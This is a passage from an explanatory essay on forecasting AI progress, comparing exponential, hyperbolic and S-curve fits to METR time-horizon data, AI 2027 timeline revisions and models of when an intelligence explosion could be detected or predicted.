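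The study gives little support for a blow-up date. Seven of the eight curves, including the winning pair of lines, have none. But it doesn't rule one out, because curves that agree for six months can diverge later. It also leaves out the hyperbola that the general growth equation would give for the METR time horizon. The hyperbola in the table applies to the logarithm of the horizon, so it rises far more steeply near its blow-up date than the omitted one would.

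Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. A line could therefore steepen because of the scale rather than faster progress. Three measures bend in the same way, which makes this less likely, but all three draw on similar skills.

### How one speed-up can look like a hyperbola

On a hyperbola, the current doubling time falls steadily to zero at the blow-up date. A single speed-up can look similar for a while. Suppose a quantity doubles every 8 months until month 0 and every 4 months afterwards. An analyst estimates its doubling time from the latest 24 months of data, then draws a straight line from the month-0 estimate through the newest one to see when the line reaches zero.

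| Month of the estimate | Estimated doubling time | Predicted blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 months | none |
| 6 | 6.4 months | month 30 |
| 12 | 5.3 months | month 36 |
| 18 | 4.6 months | month 42 |
| 24 | 4.0 months | month 48 |

For two years, each estimated doubling time is shorter than the last, although the true one changed only once. The predicted blow-up is always 24 months away, which is the length of the analyst's window. After month 24, the estimate stays at 4 months.

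A mixture of steady exponentials can also seem to accelerate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a 2026 post by Benjamin Todd, reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, total growth approaches tenfold a year but can't exceed it unless one of the companies speeds up. This explains only part of the increase, because at those steady rates the mixture that grew 4.7-fold in 2025 would have grown about sixfold in 2026, rather than 8-fold.

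### The METR time horizon's record

In METR's first results, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR found that an exponential fitted those results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Doubling times over shorter periods suggest that growth later sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

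| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last figure and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about three times in the year after Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling time of four months or less.

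Forecasts based on the older trend were too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. The 2019–2025 trend alone implied less than 20 hours. Less than two months later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

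By then the test had few tasks that were hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single curve for AI progress does not show these differences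 between capabilities.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would move the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

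The fall from about four months to 3.6 is close to 10%, so it is weak evidence that doubling times are still getting shorter. The fall from seven months to four is much larger, so its size is no reason to dismiss it.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Public models show progress only after a delay. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data, interviewed employees, and compared scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025.

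*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the score had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and central estimates under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

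The public models alone fit a single jump in level at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule this out because they continue along a steeper line. But a steeper line only shows that progress has accelerated, and it could since have settled at a constant faster pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much AI help it would take to double the pace of AI progress and keep it there. Growing compute provides part of the progress, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally, the work would have to increase by the square of that, or roughly four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find, so the help has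 to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive, though she calls the number very uncertain.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) says the findings strongly suggest that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but are weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. A near-doubling from extra labour rules out the strictest claims that compute for experiments limits progress, though that limit could still take effect later. He thinks it "could go either way".

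### The shrinking doublings in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a superexponential path for the METR time horizon, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. One argument for such a path is that an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

The table illustrates the assumption with a first doubling that takes four months and later doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 40 months.

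| Time from the start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold rise | 10-fold rise |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |
| 3 years 4 months | 1,024-fold | infinite |

After a year, the two paths differ by about 30%, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. By the third year, the assumption about which path growth follows matters more than any measurement.

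tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had a horizon of only 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. Another commenter replied that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. Getting there from 25 minutes would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. The gap was good evidence that progress was behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because doublings could be getting shorter on a later schedule.

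The forecasts behind AI 2027 have since changed several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system that a company would keep even if keeping it meant laying off all its human software engineers.

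By August the forecasters were relying less on the time horizon and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would be superexponential, and their answers led to very different forecast dates.

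The findings about Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. They calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The scenario therefore had measured capabilities improving too quickly but, if METR's guess is right, AI's contribution to research growing too slowly. The new forecast is based on that contribution, and doesn't show that the horizon followed the superexponential line.

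### A hyperbola whose dates have passed

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, one analyst fitted hyperbolas to METR's data:

H = C/(t_c − t)^q

H is the time horizon, C is a constant and q is 1/B, so a smaller q means stronger feedback. The blow-up date depended heavily on q.

| q | Feedback exponent B | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 |
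| 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 |

Even with q = 1, the hyperbola's squared error appeared to be only a third of the exponential's. The fit kept improving until q reached 40, which was a warning because a hyperbola with a very large q is almost an exponential. With the same spacing of dates, q = 40 would put the blow-up in the 2040s. The analyst preferred values of q up to 3 for other reasons, including an expectation that the blow-up would come within a few months of the first month-long horizon.

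Another analyst reran the code and found that it had treated the two curves differently. It had fitted the hyperbola to the horizon itself but the exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, then compared both by their errors in the horizon. Fitting logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, so it allows large errors in hours for the newest models. When the second analyst fitted both curves to the horizon itself, the exponential's total squared error was 0.107, about half the 0.209 of the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The first analyst accepted the correction.

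Later results provide a separate test of the two curves. In the next table, both start from GPT-5's measured horizon. The exponential is the corrected one, which doubles every four and a half months, and the hyperbola has q = 3.

| Date | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 3 | METR's estimate for a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 24 November 2025 | 4.0 hours | 5.1 hours | 4.8 hours |
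| 5 February 2026 | 5.7 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 November 2026 | 22 hours | 84,000 hours | about 40 hours |

In February 2026, the hyperbola was closer to the central estimates, but the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 included both predictions. By November, the hyperbola predicted tasks that would take a person about 40 years of full-time work, while the exponential was too low by a factor of about two. The first three blow-up dates have passed, and the measured time horizon is still finite. The dates for q = 4 and q = 5 are still to come, so the measurements haven't ruled out weaker feedback.

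The horizon can become infinite sooner under a different definition. One proposal compares AI systems with METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. It defines the horizon as the task length at which people become more reliable than the AI system. If the system's success rate falls no faster with task length than people's does, people may never become more reliable than the system, in which case the horizon is infinite.

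By this measure, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 440 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released days later, had one of 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years. The proposal's author warned against taking that figure literally. Assuming that people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22% reduced the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 to 36 minutes. An estimate this sensitive to one assumption is very weak evidence about when AI will match people at long tasks.

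### An S-curve fitted to the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) forecasts a plateau from METR's data. It fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The inflexion point falls on 6 June 2025, so on this curve progress was already slowing when the newest model was released.

The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same flaw as the first hyperbolic fit, because METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

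The simple S-curve failed quickly. It levels off at twice its height at the inflexion point, around June 2025. The best horizons measured around then were between one and a half and two hours, which puts the ceiling at about three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had already passed that ceiling, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about three times that level.

A second version, which has lasted longer, multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning. The estimated inflexion points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November results show no levelling off, though only a few months have passed since the two forecasts separated.

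Ge and colleagues have a good explanation of how S-curves could produce a long exponential. When abilities multiply together, their growth rates add. If three techniques each raise the time horizon by 5% a month, the horizon grows by almost 16% a month. When one technique stops improving, growth falls to about 10%, and when all three stop, so does growth. Progress stays exponential only if new techniques replace the old ones in time, which past growth doesn't guarantee.

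### A singularity on a Tuesday

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a deliberately absurd exercise, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five series and started a countdown to the predicted millisecond of the singularity. The series were scores on a general knowledge test, the number of tokens a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour.

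When Pedersen looked for one date that fitted all five series, the best fit was always the latest date the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant blow-up is almost a straight line over a short record, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Pedersen therefore kept only series that fitted best at a particular date and worse at later ones. Only the count of papers did, and its best-fitting date was a Tuesday in 2034.

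Removing any other series left the date unchanged. Pedersen later corrected three of the test scores, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. The Copilot series had only two data points, so a hyperbola with two adjustable constants fits them perfectly for any blow-up date. Pedersen concludes that excitement about AI is growing hyperbolically while the machines improve steadily.

That conclusion is part of the joke, but the method includes a useful check. If a fit keeps improving as the blow-up date moves further away, the data contain no evidence for a particular date. The hyperbolic fits to METR's data improved all the way to q = 40, so those data don't support a particular date either.

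### Growth in computing power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, an important input to AI progress, has been growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time lengthened from under five months to about nine, so the growth rate halved. Growth has still been close to exponential since 2024, but it has not been hyperbolic at any point in this record.

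AI progress sped up on most of the measures Epoch AI examined, whereas it should have slowed if chip sales alone set its pace. According to 凤凰网, METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute can't explain the faster progress at Anthropic, though the supporting evidence is redacted.

Companies have also raised the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, which improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. That share can't rise above 100%, so some forecasters expected progress to return to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November 2026, which shows no sign of a slowdown yet. If AI's contribution to research is now replacing the temporary boost from this shift in compute, the faster pace could last, but that alone would not make growth hyperbolic.

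## How far ahead each kind of growth can be forecast

Several curves fit the record of AI progress about equally well. Their forecasts can be similar for the next year but very different for the next ten, so the choice of curve matters more the further ahead a forecast has to reach.

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast can reach before its error exceeds a set tolerance. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp et al., 2015) traces the idea to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The horizon depends on the forecaster as well as the system. Weather forecasts, for example, reach further ahead than they did decades ago because computers and methods have improved.

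### The horizon of an exponential

If a quantity grows exponentially and a forecaster knows its growth rate only to within half a percentage point a year, a forecast t years ahead can be wrong by a factor of e^(0.005t), which reaches two after 139 years. An observer in 1900 could therefore forecast to 2039 within a factor of two, and an observer in 2000 could forecast to 2139, so the horizon moves with the observer. An error in the starting level does less harm, because a level that is 10% too high at the start makes every later value only 10% too high.

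The faster something grows, the less far ahead it can be forecast. METR's time horizon would rise 1,024-fold in three years if it doubled every 3.6 months, but 512-fold if it doubled every 4 months, and those two doubling times are hard to tell apart in the data. Forecasts based on doubling times of 4 and 7 months differ by a factor of two after about nine months.

Real growth also has good and bad years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole later path. The average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in units of the variance of one year's shock, is roughly

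τ + τ²/m

Here m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. For short records, the whole expression is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The term τ comes from future shocks, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, and becomes the larger term when the forecast covers more years than the record.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only five yearly changes each time. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. A version of the formula that allows for correlation between successive shocks described the errors well, even though some of the trends had changed during the forecast periods. But they had first dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs showed no clear fall over the full record. A forecaster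 at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the test probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

Their estimates show how widely horizons differ. The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, with large shocks, and the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, with small ones. By the simple formula, the typical error reaches a factor of two after just under 7 years for transistors and after more than 200 years for milk, far beyond the range of the test. Transistors would become about 28 times cheaper in those 7 years, so even a short horizon can cover a large change.

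### Why a blow-up date is fragile

On a hyperbola, the time remaining before the singularity is 1/(B·g), so a forecaster needs the feedback exponent B as well as the current growth rate g. The table shows how this time varies with B for a quantity now growing at 3% a year.

| B | Level after 10 years (now = 1) | Level after 30 years | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 2.5 | never |
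| 0.25 | 1.37 | 2.8 | 133 years |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 3.3 | 67 years |
| 1 | 1.43 | 10 | 33 years |

After ten years, the highest level is only 6% above the lowest. Ordinary measurement error could hide that difference, yet the blow-up dates are a century apart. Estimates of B for the world economy and population are far too imprecise to determine the date. Adding data from after 2000 moved Roodman's median from 2031 to 2047.

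Suppose the forecaster knows that B is 1 but estimates the growth rate at 3% when it is really 3.5%. The next table shows when the forecast error passes various tolerances.

| Tolerated error | Exponential | Hyperbola, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 years | 12 years |
| a factor of 2 | 139 years | 25 years |
| a factor of 10 | 461 years | 28.1 years |
| a factor of 100 | 921 years | 28.5 years |

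Accepting a larger error extends the forecast for the exponential by centuries, but it soon adds almost no time to the forecast for the hyperbola, because the true curve reaches infinity after 28.6 years.

Better measurement also does little to extend the forecast for the hyperbola. If the forecaster cuts the error in the growth rate to a tenth, the forecast for the exponential stays within a factor of two for ten times as long. The forecast for the hyperbola does so for 28 years instead of 25, and no improvement in measurement can extend it past the blow-up date.

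Waiting doesn't help much either. After 16.7 years, the true growth rate has risen from 3.5% to 8.4%. A forecaster who measures it again and underestimates it by the same proportion as before gets 7.2%. The new horizon is 10.4 years, so it ends in year 27 instead of year 25. With exponential growth, the same wait would have moved the end of the horizon by the full 16.7 years. Forecasts of a hyperbola made at different times all fail shortly before the same date, and small errors in B or g greatly change the estimate of that date.

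### When improvements arrive at random

Li and colleagues replace the smooth hyperbola with improvements that arrive at random moments. Each improvement multiplies AI capability by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as capability rises. The time until the blow-up is the sum of infinitely many random waits. This sum is certain to be finite if the returns ratio r is above 1 and certain to be infinite if r is 1 or less, so in this model chance affects when the blow-up happens but not whether it does.

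The example again has a B of 0.39 and starts at a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, so the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If improvements instead arrive at random, the result depends on how much each one contributes.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Average time to blow-up | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
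| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold rise) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Long and short waits average out when progress consists of many small improvements, but when it consists of a few large ones, the first few waits make up most of the total. With tenfold improvements, the first takes about 15 of the 25 months on average, so one slow discovery can delay the whole process by years.

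As the date approaches, the forecast range narrows in months but not in proportion to the time remaining, because after each improvement the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the time remaining is always 37% of its average. When doublings take 4.5 months on average, the 90% range for the time remaining is 9.7 to 31.9 months. When they take one month, it is 2.1 to 7.1 months. In both cases the upper end is more than three times the lower end, even for a forecaster who knows every constant in the model exactly.

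In this model, a long wait doesn't bring the next improvement any closer, so each day without one moves the expected date of the blow-up a day later. When an improvement arrives, the expected date jumps earlier. The date could therefore keep moving later for months just before the largest jump towards the blow-up.

A calendar date is therefore a poor basis for planning. Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead. Suppose a response takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready before the blow-up with 95% probability. If each improvement is the size of a doubling, preparation has to start while doublings still take about 5.6 months on average. The blow-up is then nearly two years away on average, but a run of quick discoveries could halve that time. The example begins when doublings take 4.5 months, which is already too late for 95% confidence.

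Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate theorems and are not forecasts of AI development. Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement as the model defines it, and a fixed deployment delay would remove the blow-up.

### A certain explosion with an infinite expected wait

Uncertainty about the constants has a stranger effect than uncertainty about timing. Suppose growth is certain to be hyperbolic but B could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the blow-up is one year away if B is 1. Since the time remaining is proportional to 1/B:

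- there is a 1/2 chance that the wait is between 1 and 2 years
- there is a 1/4 chance that it is between 2 and 4 years
- there is a 1/8 chance that it is between 4 and 8 years, and so on without end

Each line adds at least half a year to the average wait. There are infinitely many lines, so the average is infinite, although the explosion is certain and has an even chance of happening within two years.

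Li and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever values of r just above 1 are possible and not vanishingly unlikely. As an illustration, they choose a distribution for r that matches one of the published intervals, 0.73 to 2.09, and gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to blow-up is about 17 months, but the time has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. For long enough times, doubling the number of years only halves the chance that blow-up takes longer.

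Counting the cases in which r is too low, this distribution implies about a 63% chance of a blow-up within five years, an 11% chance of a later one and a 26% chance of none. These percentages depend on the chosen distribution and on constants that no one knows well, so they are again not forecasts. But they show that "the expected date of the singularity" may have no meaning even when the median is only 17 months away. A forecaster has to report either a median or a range, along with the chance that no blow-up occurs.

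In Tadepalli's model of research tasks, progress in efficiency is close to the borderline of r = 1, and uncertainty about its rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Better data could reduce the uncertainty about this rate, but not the randomness in when discoveries arrive.

### How soon anyone could detect acceleration

If forecast dates are unreliable, the best alternative is to detect acceleration early. Li and colleagues calculate how early this can be done under assumptions that strongly favour the observer. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows both the starting pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. After a set number of improvements, the observer decides once whether growth is steadily exponential or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

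| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements the observer must see | Rise in the pace of improvements by then | Average time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 1.7-fold | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 3-fold | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| 100% | 9 | 11-fold | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| 900% | 5 | 89-fold | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

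Small improvements give a longer warning of the blow-up, although the observer needs to see more of them. The length of any single wait between improvements is mostly luck, so one short wait is weak evidence that improvements are speeding up. A modest speed-up is detectable over 130 waits, but over only five it has to be enormous. By the time an observer of tenfold improvements can be confident, capability has risen 100,000-fold and the blow-up is little more than a week away.

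If each improvement raises the logarithm of the pace by a small amount ℓ, the observer needs about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) improvements to reach a decision. Making ℓ eight times smaller therefore requires only four times as many improvements, and the logarithm of the pace rises half as much before the decision. The number required grows this slowly because later waits differ more from what steady growth would produce, so the total evidence grows as the cube of the number of improvements.

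Real observers are in a much worse position. An observer who doesn't know the starting pace would probably need to see about 59% more improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. One who checked after every improvement, rather than once, would raise more false alarms. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would rule it out.

It is also hard to say what counts as an improvement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. An observer could count manuscripts, families or only the results that other mathematicians later use, and each count would give a different pace. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. That figure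 measures how much the company uses AI, and it is consistent with r being above or below 1.

### What a finite record can't settle

Measurements over a finite range can't prove that growth will reach infinity, because growth could slow above that range. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds that these measurements can't rule out a singularity either without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

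For example, suppose a quantity grows at exactly 3% a year until it is 100 times its starting level, then follows a hyperbola with B = 1. For the first 154 years, even the most careful observer would measure B as zero and find no sign in the data of the blow-up 33 years later.

A measured B is only limited evidence, so Ord recommends also looking at whether B is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time could shrink. These factors help because they concern the mechanism, which may continue to hold beyond the data. He also warns that growth is extremely sensitive to small differences near the borderline, while measurements of intelligence are rough. If the measured values are near the borderline, companies and regulators will find it very hard to use them to predict what happens next.

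### Finding the top of an S-curve

Forecasting when growth will level off has the same problem, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case in which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. Two such curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are identical up to 50, so even infinitely many perfect measurements below 50 could not tell them apart.

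In practice, analysts usually fit a standard S-curve, which gives an estimate of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues call this spurious certainty, since the estimate comes from the assumed shape and not from the data. The estimate also tends to be too low. Fitted curves often put the inflexion point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, likewise warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows.

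Two cases show how wrong such forecasts can be. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters repeatedly announced an imminent peak, but production kept rising. They were right to expect a ceiling because oil is finite, but they could infer little from that about when production would reach it. In July 2020, a study of COVID-19 predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October, with about 14 million infections in total. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many.

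The simple S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons follows the same pattern, since new models soon passed its ceiling. They had written that data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method for estimating time horizons doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in the exponential trend.

Even when growth is visibly slowing, a peak may not follow. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already bending. The fitted model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring infections to a peak. In the other cases, infections kept growing exponentially, but more slowly. Infections did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome doesn't show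 that the forecast was wrong. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data, the range of possible outcomes still widened rapidly.

Knowledge from outside the curve can improve a forecast. Petchey and colleagues cite a study that predicted the peaks of influenza outbreaks up to seven weeks ahead. Influenza returns every year, so forecasters have many complete curves to learn from. An independent estimate of the ceiling helps even more, as the size of the pond does for the lilies. Sandberg and colleagues tested how much knowing the growth rate helps when estimating the ceiling from five noisy points before the inflexion. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 12% too low when the rate was unknown and 4% too high when it was known. But the range of ceilings they allowed was centred on the true value, an advantage that real forecasters don't have.

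Without such knowledge, they suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflexion point as a lower bound. This rule can fail if resistance to growth builds up quickly at low levels, because the estimate is then more likely to be too high. *Forecasting* recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling.

### What stays predictable

The next doubling is much easier to forecast than the end of the curve. The table compares four smooth curves that are all growing at 3% a year now.

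| Curve | Time to the next doubling | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, B = 1 | 16.7 years | infinite after 33 years |
| Exponential | 23.1 years | grows at 3% forever |
| S-curve with a ceiling ten times the present level | 24.3 years | levels off |
| Slowing growth, B = −0.5 | 27.6 years | grows forever, ever more slowly |

A forecast that the quantity will double in 17 to 28 years is correct under all four curves, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which one is true. The same holds for AI progress over months. But a sudden jump to a new growth rate would make the forecast wrong, and forecasters couldn't predict the jump from any of these curves.

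The order of events is also predictable. A quantity that grows smoothly passes 100 before it passes 1,000, whatever its curve, so reaching 100 can serve as the signal to start preparing for 1,000. Very large single improvements weaken this rule because they can take the quantity from below 100 to above 1,000 in one step.

The time between the signal and the threshold depends on the curve. If the quantity is growing at 3% a year when it passes 100, it reaches 1,000 after 77 years on an exponential and after 30 on a hyperbola with B = 1. Preparations that start at 100 and take 40 years would finish in time on the exponential but ten years late on the hyperbola.
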